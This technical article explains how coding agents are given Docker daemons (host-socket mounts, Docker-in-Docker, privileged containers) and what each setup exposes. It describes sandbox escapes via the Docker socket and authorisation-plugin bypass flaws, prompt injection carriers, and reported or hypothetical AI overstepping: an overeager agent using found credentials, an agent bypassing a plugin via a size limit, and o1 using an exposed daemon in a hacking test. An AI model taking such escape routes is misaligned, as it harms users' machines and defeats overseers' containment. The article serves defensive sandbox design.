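# Docker-in-Docker and sidecar daemons for coding agents: how they work and what they expose

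## What is a container daemon, and why would a coding agent need one?

A container daemon is a background program that builds images and starts containers when other programs ask it to. The best known is the Docker daemon, part of Docker's software for packaging and running applications. Development teams use it to run a program in the same environment on every laptop and test server, and many projects are now set up to rely on it. A coding agent (a language model with tools for editing files and running commands) working on one of these projects needs access to a daemon to test its code. Which daemon it is given largely determines how much of the machine it can control.

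### Images, containers and the shared kernel

Docker's platform overview defines an image as a read-only template with instructions for creating a container. In practice, an image contains an application and the libraries and system files it needs. A developer lists the steps for building an image in a text file called a Dockerfile. Each instruction adds a layer to the image, and a rebuild recreates only the layers that have changed. Registries such as Docker Hub store images so that other machines can download them.

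A container is a runnable instance of an image. It has its own writable layer on top of the image's files, and removing the container deletes that layer. From the inside it looks like a separate machine, with its own files, network address and root user. But an ordinary container is only a process on the host, as the University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* explains, and it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that manages memory, files, devices and network connections for every program. Sharing a kernel makes containers quick to start and lets many run side by side with little overhead, but a flaw in that kernel can undo the separation between all of them. Some arrangements therefore put the agent in a virtual machine that boots its own kernel.

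Several Linux kernel features separate containers. Red Hat describes namespaces as determining what a process can see. A process in a container sees only that container's processes and has its own network interfaces. Containers on the same host can still communicate with each other. Docker's security documentation compares them to physical machines on a common Ethernet switch and leaves restricting the traffic to the administrator.

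Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container uses, which keeps one container from starving the others of resources. They don't protect one container's data from another.

Linux divides root's authority into separate powers called capabilities. One lets a program listen on a network port below 1024, and another lets it load modules into the kernel. Docker starts containers with a short list of capabilities, so root inside a container can do far less than root on the host, but it is still the same user to the kernel. Docker can use user namespaces to map root in the container to an ordinary user outside it, but they are off by default.

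Seccomp filters system calls, the requests through which a program asks the kernel to do something. Docker's default seccomp profile lists the calls a container may make and blocks the rest, around 44 out of more than 300. The blocked calls include those that mount a filesystem, load a kernel module or reboot the machine. Datadog Security Labs demonstrates the filter with a command that requests new namespaces, which fails in an ordinary container but succeeds with the filter off. These restrictions matter because a daemon has to mount filesystems and create namespaces to start a container.

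Security modules add rules about which files and operations a program may use, whichever user runs it. AppArmor attaches a profile to each program, and Docker loads one called docker-default, which applies to containers but not to the daemon. SELinux, the module on Red Hat's systems, uses labels. In *How extensively does AppArmor lock down Docker containers?*, a contributor to an Ubuntu mailing list wrote that a process that breaks out of one container still cannot open files with another container's label.

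Most of these protections are settings that can be changed in the request to start a container. The request can turn off the seccomp filter, add capabilities or name a different AppArmor profile. Docker warns that even the defaults may isolate a container incompletely, especially in combination with a kernel flaw. How well a container is isolated therefore depends a good deal on who writes the request.

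### From "docker run" to the kernel

Suppose a developer types `docker run` to start a container from an Ubuntu image. The request passes through these programs:

1. The client, which is the `docker` command itself, turns the command into a request and writes it to the Docker socket, the file /var/run/docker.sock. Docker Compose, which starts a set of containers from one configuration file, is another client. Any program that can write to the socket can act as one.
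2. The Docker daemon reads the request. It fetches the image from a registry if the host has no copy, creates the container, and gives it a writable layer and a network interface with an address.
3. A second daemon, containerd, lays out the container's filesystem on disk and prepares its configuration. It then starts a small helper program, the shim.
4. The shim calls runc, the low-level runtime, and passes it the configuration. runc makes the system calls that create the container and start the process inside it.
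5. The kernel carries out those calls, and from then on it enforces the limits.

containerd's *Runtime V2* documents steps 3 and 4. Namespaces, the image mount, the AppArmor and seccomp profiles and the capabilities all have to be in place before the process starts, as *How the docker container creation process works (from docker run to runc)* (2018) points out. runc applies what the configuration contains and has no policy of its own. It is also replaceable. Quarkslab traces it to the Open Container Initiative, a standards project, and containerd accepts any runtime that follows the same specification. Some of the safer arrangements for agents make use of that and put a different runtime in runc's place.

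The Docker daemon runs as root unless an administrator has chosen rootless mode, and it carries out requests with root's authority even when the client runs as an ordinary user with no special rights. Docker's security documentation says that only trusted users should control the daemon, because a client can request a container that shares any directory of the host, including the top-level directory, and the container can then alter those files without restriction.

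The daemon's main protection from its clients is the file permission on the socket. Early versions of Docker listened on a local network port instead, but the developers abandoned that because a web page could trick the user's browser into sending requests to it. On a standard Linux installation, root owns the socket, and members of the "docker" group can also use it. Docker's installation guide warns that the group "grants root-level privileges to the user", and that permanent membership opens the socket to every process in the member's login session. That includes a coding agent the member starts from a terminal. The file permission controls who can send requests but doesn't limit what they can request.

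### Why the agent asks for one

A web application that keeps its orders in a PostgreSQL database might use Testcontainers for its tests. This open-source library starts real databases, browsers and other services in throwaway containers. Docker (2024), in a blog post that also advertises its hosted version of the library, says developers like it because the tests run against the actual service and need no mocks, which are stand-ins that return prepared answers. When a test begins, the library sends the daemon a request for a fresh PostgreSQL container. The test queries that database, and the library then removes the container. Another repository might instead use a Compose file to start the database, the application and a message queue with one command.

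Suppose a user asks the agent to speed up a slow query, and the agent rewrites it and runs the tests. If the agent can't reach a daemon, the tests stop during set-up, before they run any of the new code, and the error message may point to the wrong cause. In *MacOS sandbox blocking Docker socket connection*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that its agent fails every time it tries to run a Rails application's tests, and blames "no local MySQL". The database was running in a container, and the same command worked whenever the user pasted it into a normal terminal. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide for people who confine an agent's commands, lists "Cannot connect to Docker daemon" among the failures that look like unrelated bugs but are caused by an overly strict sandbox.

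A coding agent can sometimes do without a daemon. In the thread *Codex docker in docker in environment setup*, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote that he wanted it to run integration tests and try out the application while debugging, but that parts of the application depended on other containers. Another contributor had asked Codex to find an alternative. After a while it worked out how to install PostgreSQL and the message system Kafka directly, and he saved the steps in an instruction file for later sessions. This is a good solution if every service can be installed in the agent's environment, but the tests then run against a different setup from the one the project prescribes.

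Another option is to run the containers on someone else's machine, but then the difficulty is reaching that machine over the network. *Testcontainers Cloud cannot connect from Codex Cloud* describes a user who obtained a remote worker for his tests, but every connection to it failed.

Neither workaround helps when the agent needs to test the container itself. OpenHands' *Running Docker in the Agent Sandbox*, the documentation of a commercial platform for coding agents, describes an agent that changes a Dockerfile without a daemon as "editing the file blind". The agent cannot check whether the image builds, the program inside it starts, or the services in a Compose file find each other. It also cannot run build tools that are published only as images. If the agent tested its change to the slow query against a mock database, passing tests would not show that PostgreSQL accepts the new query,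 let alone that the query is faster, because a mock returns the answer that its author put into it.

So a coding agent does need a container daemon, at least for projects of this kind, but using one requires access to a program that normally runs as root.

### What the agent's code can reach

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by a team that tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, says that coding agents "perform arbitrary code execution by design". An agent that develops against tests has to run the code it writes. Checks inside the agent's own software, such as a list of permitted commands, can inspect the command that the agent issues but not the processes that the command starts. Container commands are an extreme case. A user who permits `docker compose up` has permitted whatever the Compose file, the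 Dockerfiles and the downloaded images contain, and the agent may have just written some of those files. The usual remedy is to ask the user to approve each step, but NVIDIA's team warns that people get into the habit of approving without reading.

Much of the code that runs comes from neither the agent nor its user. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), a post promoting the company's own sandbox product, describes a March 2026 attack on the component that runs the vulnerability scanner Trivy in automated builds. The attackers replaced 76 of the component's 77 version tags. For about 12 hours, builds that relied on those tags ran code that searched memory for cloud credentials and SSH keys. An agent takes the same kind of risk each time it installs a package or pulls an image.

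It is therefore more useful to ask what the code can reach than whether it is trustworthy. According to the University of Cambridge's guide, the damage an agent can do "is bounded by what it can reach", and a developer's machine usually holds cloud credentials, SSH keys and access to production systems.

Apart from hostile code of that sort, harm can arise in three ways, the simplest of which is model error. A March 2026 post by Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for one that belongs to the test. On a daemon shared by several projects, such an agent might delete another project's database while cleaning up after its tests. Docker's *Run your coding agent in a sandbox* says more generally that mistakes can affect more when an agent has direct access to the user's machine.

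Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent will read, so that the agent works for the attacker. According to NVIDIA's team, these instructions can appear in repositories, pull requests, git histories, the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session, and responses from outside tools. The Cambridge guide says that there is no reliable way to guarantee that an agent will never follow them.

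The remaining cause is a model that pursues its task by unauthorised means, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. The summary of Anthropic's post by gu-log (2026) gives the examples of an agent using a credential it has come across and removing something that it thought was blocking its work. An agent is in the same position if it cannot start its test database and finds a Docker socket that nobody meant it to use. Anthropic separately lists misaligned models, which have goals of their own, and wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. The distinction makes little difference to sandbox design, because the sandbox has to contain any model that goes beyond what its user allowed.

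Some of these causes are probably harder to contain than others. A mistake affects whatever is nearby, so giving the agent its own daemon may be enough protection, because a mistaken clean-up would then delete only the agent's containers. An attacker using injected text may know of a specific weakness and target it, and a model may try one route after another to finish its task. A setup that protects well against accidents can still fail in these two cases.

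The table sorts the five arrangements by which daemon the agent can use, as Docker's *Architecture* does for several of them.

| Arrangement | Where the daemon runs |
| --- | --- |
| Host-socket mount (Docker-outside-of-Docker) | On the host, outside the agent's container |
| Docker-in-Docker | Inside the agent's container |
| Sidecar daemon | In a second container beside the agent's |
| Nested daemon with reduced privilege | Inside a container, where its root user has no root authority on the host |
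| Daemon in a virtual machine | Inside a virtual machine with its own kernel, together with the agent |

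## What does an agent gain when it can reach the host's own Docker daemon?

The simplest way to give a containerised agent a daemon is to share the one that started its container. In this setup, called a host-socket mount, the operator bind-mounts the host's Docker socket into the agent's container and installs the `docker` client there. It is appealing largely because it takes one line of configuration and doesn't require a privileged container, but it gives the agent root-level control of the host.

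### Containers start beside the agent

When the agent runs `docker run`, the request goes through the socket to the host's daemon, which starts the new container next to the agent's. qa4code's blog post *Whale inception* (2019) gives an example with three containers that seem to sit one inside another. `docker ps` lists all three side by side, whether it runs on the host or inside a container. An agent with the socket can therefore see, stop or delete the containers of every project on the machine.

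The daemon also treats every path in a request as a host path. Suppose a developer keeps a project in /home/ana/shop, and the agent's container shows that directory at /work/app. The agent edits the code and wants to test it in a fresh container, so it asks the daemon to mount /work/app in the new container.

1. The client puts the path /work/app into the request. It doesn't send any files.
2. The daemon looks for /work/app on the host, where the project has a different path.
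3. If the host has no such directory, the daemon creates an empty one and mounts it. If the host happens to have a directory with that name, the daemon mounts that one, whatever it contains.
4. The test container starts normally, and the test finds either no code or the wrong code.

This failure is confusing because the agent can list its files at /work/app and the daemon reports no error. The usual fix is to mount the project at the same path in the agent's container as on the host, so /home/ana/shop refers to the same directory in both places. Building the code into an image also works, because the client sends the files with the build request.

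Port numbers cause a similar problem. In qa4code's example, the first container is using port 8080 on the host, so the daemon can't start a web server that needs the same port. Two agents that start the same Compose file would have the same conflict. Even when the port is free, the new service is published on the host, so a test inside the agent's container can't reach it at "localhost", which refers to the agent's container.

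### Why access to the daemon amounts to root

These problems have workarounds, but the daemon's authority is harder to deal with. Docker describes its default authorisation model as "all-or-nothing", meaning anyone who can reach the daemon can run any Docker command. The daemon runs as root and can mount any host directory in a container on request, so an agent can use it to read the host's SSH keys and cloud credentials. The agent can also change the host's scheduled jobs, which the host then runs as root.

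Quarkslab demonstrates that a program with access to the Docker socket can also run commands inside any container on the host. An agent working on one project could therefore read another project's database without touching the host's files.

An agent whose container mounts the host's Docker socket can get root on the host without exploiting a flaw in Docker or the kernel. Restricting the agent's own container doesn't prevent this. Even if an operator removes all its capabilities and keeps the default seccomp filter, those settings apply only to that container, and the agent chooses the settings for the next one it asks the daemon to start.

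A rootless daemon reduces the damage because a client gains only the permissions of the user running the daemon. On a developer's laptop, though, that user's files usually include the SSH keys and cloud credentials that an attacker would want most.

### A read-only mount does not help

Mounting the socket read-only doesn't stop the agent from changing containers. As Quarkslab explains, the socket file only serves as an address where two programs can connect. The read-only option stops the container from deleting the file or changing its permissions. Connecting to the daemon doesn't change the file, so the kernel allows it, and the agent can then send requests to delete containers as well as list them.

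Removing the agent's permission to connect would stop it from using Docker at all, so limiting what it can do requires a program that inspects its requests.

### Filtering what the agent may request

A socket proxy holds the real socket and gives the agent a substitute. It forwards requests to some Docker API endpoints and refuses the rest. The daemon can also send each request to an authorisation plugin, which approves or denies it before the daemon acts on it.

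A proxy works well for an agent that only needs to look at containers. *One Megabyte to Root* (Tokarev, 2026), a report from the data-security company Cyera, recommends one that lets clients list containers but not create them. But a coding agent that uses Testcontainers or Compose has to create containers. A request for an ordinary PostgreSQL container goes to the same address as a request for a container with the host's whole filesystem mounted. The two differ only in the request body, which contains the settings, so a proxy that doesn't check the body can only allow both or refuse both.

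"May create containers" is therefore a much broader permission than it sounds. To grant it safely, a filter has to read the body and judge every setting that could weaken the new container's isolation. Tokarev lists ten kinds of restriction that a policy might place on the body, including these:

| Setting in the request | What the new container gains |
| --- | --- |
| Privileged mode | All capabilities and full access to devices |
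| Mount of the host's top-level directory | Every file on the host, to read or change |
| SYS_ADMIN, a broad capability | The power to mount filesystems, among other routes to the host |
| The host's process namespace | A view of every process on the host, including secrets in their environment variables |
| The host's network | Access to the host's traffic and to the cloud service that issues the machine's credentials |
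| Seccomp or AppArmor turned off | System calls or file operations that Docker normally blocks |
| A disk device | Direct access to the disk, bypassing file permissions |

Some of these settings are enough to take over the host, while others only remove one layer of protection. Tokarev points out that a policy that blocks privileged containers but allows SYS_ADMIN together with the host's process namespace still leaves the host fully exposed. The filter also has to cover requests that don't create containers, because an agent that can run commands inside an existing privileged container doesn't need to create another.

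Allowing only listed settings is safer because it also blocks the ones nobody thought of. This could work for a single project with a fixed Compose file, but an agent that works on many repositories will keep needing new mounts, ports and networks, and somebody has to decide whether each one is safe. The policy would probably become either too loose to protect the host or too strict to run the tests.

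### How the plugins were bypassed

Even a well-written policy works only if the plugin receives the whole request. Two flaws in Docker Engine, the software that contains the daemon, allowed requests to reach the plugin without their bodies. Both have CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly reported vulnerabilities.

The older flaw, CVE-2024-41110, affected requests that declared a length of zero but still had a body. The daemon sent the plugin such a request without its body, then applied the settings in the body. A plugin that approved any request without a forbidden setting would therefore let it through. According to Docker, the flaw was discovered in 2018 and fixed in January 2019, but the fix was missing from version 19.03 and later releases. Docker noticed this in April 2024 and published patches that July. Docker called the likelihood of exploitation low, although the Cyber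 Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Docker Engine* gives the severity as 10 out of 10.

The 2024 fix was incomplete. Tokarev read the patch and found that the daemon still did not send the plugin any request body larger than one megabyte. This flaw is CVE-2026-34040, and he traces it to February 2016, when Docker introduced authorisation plugins. He tested the bypass with a demonstration plugin on version 27.5.1. He says it works against every plugin that inspects request bodies, which seems right, because the daemon discards the body before any plugin receives it.

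| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2024-41110 | Docker Engine 19.03 and later, up to 27.1.0; Docker Desktop up to 4.32.0 | Engine releases after 23.0.14, 26.1.4 and 27.1.0 in their respective series; Desktop 4.33 |
| CVE-2026-34040 | Docker Engine before 29.3.1; Docker Desktop before 4.66.1 | Engine 29.3.1; Desktop 4.66.1 |

The newer fix raises the limit to four megabytes and rejects anything larger, so an oversized request no longer goes through without inspection. Tokarev notes that a related gap remains, because a daemon reply larger than 64 kilobytes can reach the client before the plugin has approved or rejected it. This might reveal a password stored in another container's settings.

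OSV's *GHSA-x744-4wpc-v9h2* (2026) gives the newer flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34040* reproduces the official advisory, which again calls exploitation unlikely and states that people who don't use authorisation plugins are unaffected. This doesn't protect someone who has given an agent the socket without a plugin, since the agent then has nothing to bypass. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34040* includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that listed no known exploitation as of April 1, 2026.

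Docker Desktop, the company's application for developers' computers, can also restrict which commands a container sends through a mounted socket. The restrictions are part of Enhanced Container Isolation, a feature for business customers. Docker reports that version 4.46.0 ignored the configuration for these restrictions, so even correctly configured restrictions had no effect. Docker fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-10657, in version 4.47.0.

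Tokarev also describes a hypothetical agent that bypasses a plugin without an attacker's help. The agent needs a configuration file on the host, the plugin refuses the mount, and the agent finds the size limit in Docker's source code. He gives no example of this happening with CVE-2026-34040, but it is plausible because an early version of OpenAI's o1 model used a daemon left reachable by mistake to complete a hacking test in 2024.

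### Agents that shipped with the socket exposed

In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source agents that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses in a system. The researchers took the role of the owner of the system under attack and tried to take over the computer of the person running the agent. Several of the researchers work for Cracken, which sells products in the same field, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

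Four of the 12 exposed the host's socket in some form:

- DarkMoon mounted it in the container where the model's commands run. Anyone who could run code there could become root on the host.
- PentAGI had the same weakness by default, because its example settings file turned the mount on. Users who followed the quick-start instructions got it without choosing it.
- CAI mounted it in its development setup. Its production container was privileged and used the host's network, so it gave access to the host in other ways.
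- RedAmon kept the socket in a helper service, but the service accepted requests without authentication and let the caller influence which image it ran.

RedAmon's case is the most useful for designing a safer setup. The attacker could make the helper run any image they chose on the host's network, but the researchers counted this as only a partial escape. The helper seems to have limited the damage by choosing the container's other settings itself. Authenticating callers and accepting only a short list of images would have prevented this attack.

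The researchers escaped to the host in some form with 10 of the 12 agents. They report full control of the host in eight cases in the text but mark nine in the summary table. Three of the 12 agents had no sandbox to escape from.

An attacker first needs to run code inside the agent's container. Pasquini and colleagues did this by leaving a program with a hidden vulnerability on the target system, where the agent seemed to need it. They tested ten penetration-testing agents, rebuilt in a common framework, with six models. The agent downloaded and ran the program in 97.8% of 180 runs, and the failures came from models that refused to start the penetration test. This rate may not carry over to coding agents, which don't normally attack hostile systems. But coding agents do install packages and run code from repositories, and hostile code running in a container with the Docker socket mounted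 gets the same access whatever the agent's intended job is.

The audit recommends never mounting the socket where the model can run arbitrary commands. Tools that need special privileges should run in separate containers, and the agent should reach them through an interface that offers only the necessary operations. For example, a coding agent might get a command that runs the project's test suite, with the image and mounts fixed in advance. This is easier to secure than general access to Docker, but it wouldn't let the agent test a new Compose file.

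### A sandbox that leaves the socket within reach

This problem also affects agents that run outside containers. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, Lisichkin (2026) tested the coding agents Codex (OpenAI), Cursor and Gemini CLI (Google) on macOS for the security company Pillar Security. Each ran directly on the Mac, in a sandbox that stopped it from writing outside its workspace. Docker Desktop was also running, and the user had allowed the agent network access.

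With those settings, all three agents could reach Docker's socket. The sandbox blocked writes to files, but macOS treats connecting to a socket as a network operation, so permission to use the network also let the agents connect to the daemon. Through it, they could read and write the user's entire home directory.

On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs the daemon inside a Linux virtual machine, so root on the daemon's host is root in that virtual machine, not on the Mac. Docker says in its advisory on CVE-2024-41110 that privilege escalation through that flaw is limited to the virtual machine. But the virtual machine also has access to the user's files, so that containers can mount project directories, and Lisichkin reached the home directory through that file sharing. Someone who controls the daemon may therefore be able to read the Mac owner's SSH keys, even without root on the Mac.

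The three vendors responded differently:

- Cursor rated the problem as high severity and released a fix, after which Lisichkin could no longer reproduce it.
- OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid a reward, but it classified the report as informational and declined to assign a CVE number. It said that the problem depended on the user's configuration, and that Codex's current permission system blocks such sockets unless the user allows them.
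- The Gemini CLI team didn't consider it a bug, because its documentation already describes the risk.

As OpenAI says, a user has to change a setting first, but people usually turn on network access so that an agent can download packages, and few would expect this to include control of a local daemon. A separate permission for local sockets, off by default, blocks this route without cutting off downloads. That default can also interfere with legitimate work, as in the earlier example, where a blocked socket stopped a Cursor user's Rails tests.

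### A daemon reachable with no socket mounted

Until August 2025, a flaw in Docker Desktop (CVE-2025-9074) let any Linux container reach the daemon over Docker Desktop's internal network without a password, even if the socket wasn't mounted. An agent in an ordinary container could use the daemon to control other containers and start new ones.

Docker's record of the flaw, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), lists Docker Desktop versions from 4.25 up to but not including 4.44.3 as affected and gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10. A container could reach the daemon even if the user had turned off the setting that exposes it on a network port. In some setups, such as Docker Desktop on Windows with the WSL backend, which runs Linux alongside Windows, a container could also mount the computer's drive with the privileges of the user running Docker Desktop. The Hacker News'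 *Container Escape Vulnerability* (2025) describes the flaw as affecting Windows and macOS, but Docker's record also lists Linux.

According to Docker's security announcements, version 4.44.3 fixed the flaw on August 20, 2025, and Enhanced Container Isolation does not protect against it, so the remedy is to update. It is less clear whether attackers have used the flaw. In its August 2025 assessment, CISA recorded only a proof of concept, but a third-party feed in GCVE reported successful exploitation that December, with 70% confidence.

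An administrator can create a similar exposure by setting the daemon to listen on a network port. Quarkslab notes that such connections are unencrypted and unauthenticated by default, so any container that can reach the port can control the daemon. Turning the listener off removes this exposure. If other machines need the port, requiring client certificates can keep the agent from controlling the daemon, as long as the agent's container doesn't hold one.

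## Why does a Docker daemon inside a container need privilege?

An agent with its own Docker daemon doesn't need the host's. The oldest way to provide one is Docker-in-Docker, which runs a second Docker daemon inside a container. Jérôme Petazzoni, an engineer at dotCloud, which created Docker, introduced it in a September 2013 blog post (Docker, 2013). It relied on the new "privileged" mode in Docker 0.6, which lets a container do almost anything its host can.

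Docker-in-Docker was originally meant to speed up work on Docker itself. Developers used to stop their daemon and start the modified one each time they tested a change. With a nested daemon, they could build and run the new version in one step without stopping the working one. Petazzoni also suggested a service that would give each user a private daemon, which is close to what a coding agent needs. He warned that these daemons "can easily escalate to the host" and advised anyone offering them to the public to restrict their capabilities and devices first.

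### What starting a container requires

Suppose an operator installs the Docker daemon in an ordinary container, and the agent asks it for a PostgreSQL container. The daemon runs as root there, but the work it has to do with containerd and runc is exactly what Docker's default restrictions forbid:

1. **Mounting the image.** The daemon stacks the image's layers and a writable layer into one filesystem, which it has to mount. The kernel requires the SYS_ADMIN capability for this, and an ordinary container doesn't have it. The default seccomp and AppArmor profiles also block mounts.
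2. **Creating namespaces.** According to Docker, the seccomp profile blocks the calls that create namespaces. Most kinds also require SYS_ADMIN. User namespaces don't, so for those the filter is the main barrier.
3. **Changing the root directory.** runc makes the image's files the top-level directory of the new process. The seccomp profile blocks the usual call for this, pivot_root.
4. **Setting resource limits.** runc creates a control group by writing to files under /sys/fs/cgroup. An ordinary container can only read them.
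5. **Connecting the network.** The daemon creates a virtual network interface and attaches it to a bridge, a software switch that links its containers. This requires the NET_ADMIN capability. Docker's *Running containers* shows a command that adds an interface. It fails in an ordinary container and works once the operator adds NET_ADMIN.
6. **Writing firewall rules.** The rules let containers reach outside addresses and publish their ports. They also require NET_ADMIN, whether the daemon uses iptables or the newer nftables, which Docker plans to make the default. The daemon may also need to turn on packet forwarding through a file under /proc/sys, which is read-only in an ordinary container.

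In an ordinary container, an unmodified daemon fails before it can receive the request for PostgreSQL, because it tries to set up its bridge and firewall rules when it starts. *Running containers* attributes the failure to ordinary containers' lack of access to the host's devices, but this is only one of the obstacles.

An operator could try to lift each restriction separately. *Docker in Docker*, an early wiki page from Moby, the open-source project behind Docker Engine, describes trying this with AppArmor, then turning it off completely "because finding the exact permissions was cumbersome". Seccomp is easier because Docker's default profile adjusts to the capabilities an operator adds. But a container with SYS_ADMIN and without AppArmor already has routes to the host, so this approach is only somewhat safer than --privileged.

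### What --privileged changes

Karlsson, in *docs: clarify what the --privileged flag does*, a change to Docker's reference documentation, lists seven effects. They make up the first seven rows of this table:

| Protection | Ordinary container | Privileged container |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | 14 | All that the kernel defines |
| Seccomp | Default profile | No filter |
| AppArmor | docker-default profile | No profile |
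| SELinux | Label that confines the process | Label disabled |
| Devices | A few harmless ones, such as /dev/null | All devices of the host |
| /sys, which exposes kernel and hardware settings | Read-only | Writable |
| Control group files | Read-only | Writable |
| Sensitive files in /proc and /sys | Hidden or read-only | Visible, and writable where the kernel allows it |

The last row covers restrictions on files such as /proc/kcore, which exposes the kernel's memory. In November 2025, Docker released fixes for three flaws in runc that let a container bypass the limits on writing to /proc, and said all three allowed a full breakout. A privileged container can write to those files without such a flaw.

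Turning off seccomp also exposes more of the kernel to attack. Datadog Security Labs gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, a kernel flaw that attackers could exploit only with a system call that Docker's default filter blocks. Docker still adds to the filter, which now blocks io_uring, an interface for fast file and network operations, because attackers can use flaws in it to break out of containers. The filter also blocks sockets for the kernel's cryptographic functions, in response to CVE-2026-31431. None of these blocks apply to a privileged container.

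The `--privileged` flag leaves the container's namespaces in place. A privileged container normally still has its own process list, network interfaces and root directory, so from the inside it looks much like any other container. This may be why it is easy to underestimate how much access it has.

### Reading the capability mask

Linux records a process's capabilities as a number in which each binary digit, or bit, stands for one capability. For root in an ordinary Docker container, the number is 0xa80425fb. The prefix 0x means that it is hexadecimal, so each of the eight digits after it represents four bits. The last digit, b, is 1011 in binary. Counting from the right and starting at zero, bits 0, 1 and 3 are on. The other digits work the same way:

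| Digit, from the right | Bits that are on | Capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b | 0, 1, 3 | CHOWN, DAC_OVERRIDE, FOWNER |
| f | 4, 5, 6, 7 | FSETID, KILL, SETGID, SETUID |
| 5 | 8, 10 | SETPCAP, NET_BIND_SERVICE |
| 2 | 13 | NET_RAW |
| 4 | 18 | SYS_CHROOT |
| 0 | None | None |
| 8 | 27 | MKNOD |
| a | 29, 31 | AUDIT_WRITE, SETFCAP |

That makes 14 capabilities. *Docker Runtime Capabilities* (2019), a personal blog post, decodes the same number, and the 14 names match the defaults in Docker's current reference. Most of them concern file ownership, user identities and signals, which ordinary installation scripts and servers often need.

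The capability mask lacks the two capabilities the nested daemon needs most. SYS_ADMIN is bit 21, which is off because it falls under the hex digit 0. NET_ADMIN is bit 12, which is off in the hex digit 2.

Docker's reference lists 27 more capabilities that an operator can add, for a total of 41. With all of them on, the capability bitmask is 0x1ffffffffff, which is 41 ones in binary. The additional capabilities include SYS_MODULE, for loading kernel modules, and SYS_RAWIO, for direct access to hardware ports.

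The protections also depend on each other. MKNOD is in the default set and lets root create a file that represents the host's disk. This is fairly harmless in an ordinary container because the device restrictions stop root from opening the disk through that file, but --privileged removes those restrictions.

An agent can't add the missing capabilities from inside the container. Red Hat explains that once Docker drops a capability before starting a container, no process in the container can get it back, even by running a program that normally gives its user root's powers. The request that creates the outer container has to include the privilege, so the operator decides whether to grant it, as long as the agent can't change the configuration behind that request.

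### Storage faults and their remedies

Privilege lets the nested daemon mount filesystems, but not every filesystem works on top of every other. In 2013 Docker normally used a layered filesystem called AUFS, and AUFS layers can't be stored on AUFS. The outer daemon had already put the container's files on AUFS, so the nested daemon couldn't store its images there. Docker later moved to overlayfs, whose writable layer similarly can't be stored on another overlayfs.

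One way around this is the vfs storage driver, which works on any filesystem. It is slow and wasteful because it makes a full copy of the files for every layer. An image with a 1 GB base and nine further layers that change only a few small files takes up a little over 1 GB on a layered filesystem. With vfs it takes up about 10 GB, and each container started from it adds another copy. Early versions of docker:dind, Docker's ready-made image for nested daemons, used vfs by default because it was the only driver certain to work.

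Petazzoni's first image already included a better remedy, which was to make /var/lib/docker, where the daemon keeps its images and containers, a volume. The outer daemon stores a volume in an ordinary directory on the host, outside the container's layered filesystem. The nested daemon can then put its own layered filesystem on top of that directory, and the images survive if the operator replaces the container but keeps the volume.

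Docker Engine 29, released in November 2025 according to endoflife.date's *Docker Engine*, stores images through containerd by default on new installations. A separately installed containerd keeps them in its own directory, such as /var/lib/containerd, which a volume at /var/lib/docker doesn't cover. The images end up on the layered filesystem unless the operator adds a second volume. Docker is testing a mode that runs containerd inside the daemon and keeps its data under /var/lib/docker, so that one volume is enough.

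A new nested daemon starts with no images, so it has to download PostgreSQL even if the host already has a copy. Ten agents need ten downloads and ten sets of files. Each set is also larger than it used to be because, according to Docker, the new image store keeps each downloaded layer in both compressed and unpacked form.

Each running daemon needs its own volume for /var/lib/docker, because Docker's developers designed the daemon on the assumption that no other program touches that directory. Mounting the host's /var/lib/docker in the agent's container, or sharing one volume between several agents, would save space, but daemons that share the directory don't coordinate their changes. Starting a simple container may work, but when two daemons download the same image, one can overwrite or delete files that the other is using. Reusing a volume is safe if the first daemon has stopped before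 the next one starts.

### What has improved since 2013

Some of the early faults have disappeared. Docker has dropped AUFS and Device Mapper, a storage driver that at first let daemons on the same machine see and damage each other's images. Control groups (cgroups) used to be divided into several trees, and nested containers wouldn't start if the devices tree was combined with another. The workaround was to stop every container and remount each tree separately. cgroup v2 has a single tree, so this problem can't occur.

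cgroup v2 introduced a different problem, because a group generally can't pass resource controls to its subgroups while it still contains processes of its own. A nested daemon needs such subgroups for its containers, but the container's processes start out in the top group. Petazzoni's *DinD*, a start-up script that other developers have since extended, now deals with this automatically:

1. It creates a subgroup called "init".
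2. It moves all the container's processes there.
3. It turns on the resource controls for subgroups.
4. If another process has appeared in the top group in the meantime, it tries again.

An earlier version moved only the first process, so the third step could fail with "Device or resource busy". Moby's *DinD* records Akihiro Suda's fix.

Security modules were harder to handle, because the nested daemon might try to apply profiles that conflicted with those of the outer one. In his 2013 post, Petazzoni suggested running the container without AppArmor if this happened. The current script instead gives the nested daemon access to the kernel's AppArmor settings, so it can apply profiles to the containers it starts. According to a comment in the script, this access may let a container turn off its own restrictions, but "this should not be an issue" because the container is already running privileged.

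The standard Docker-in-Docker setup still needs privilege, although newer runtimes and rootless daemons can reduce that need. Most of the storage and control group faults now have routine fixes. Those faults may once have justified Docker's claim, in a post advertising its hosted Testcontainers service, that Docker-in-Docker "often introduces more problems than it solves".

### How agents get a nested daemon today

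Many users get Docker-in-Docker from the docker:dind image. Its documentation, *What is Docker in Docker?*, generally advises against running Docker inside Docker, with exceptions such as developing Docker itself. It says the image needs --privileged to work properly and that the flag "provides full access to the host environment". In March 2026, the company Chainguard's own build of the image had similar defaults, with the daemon running as root and /var/lib/docker as a volume.

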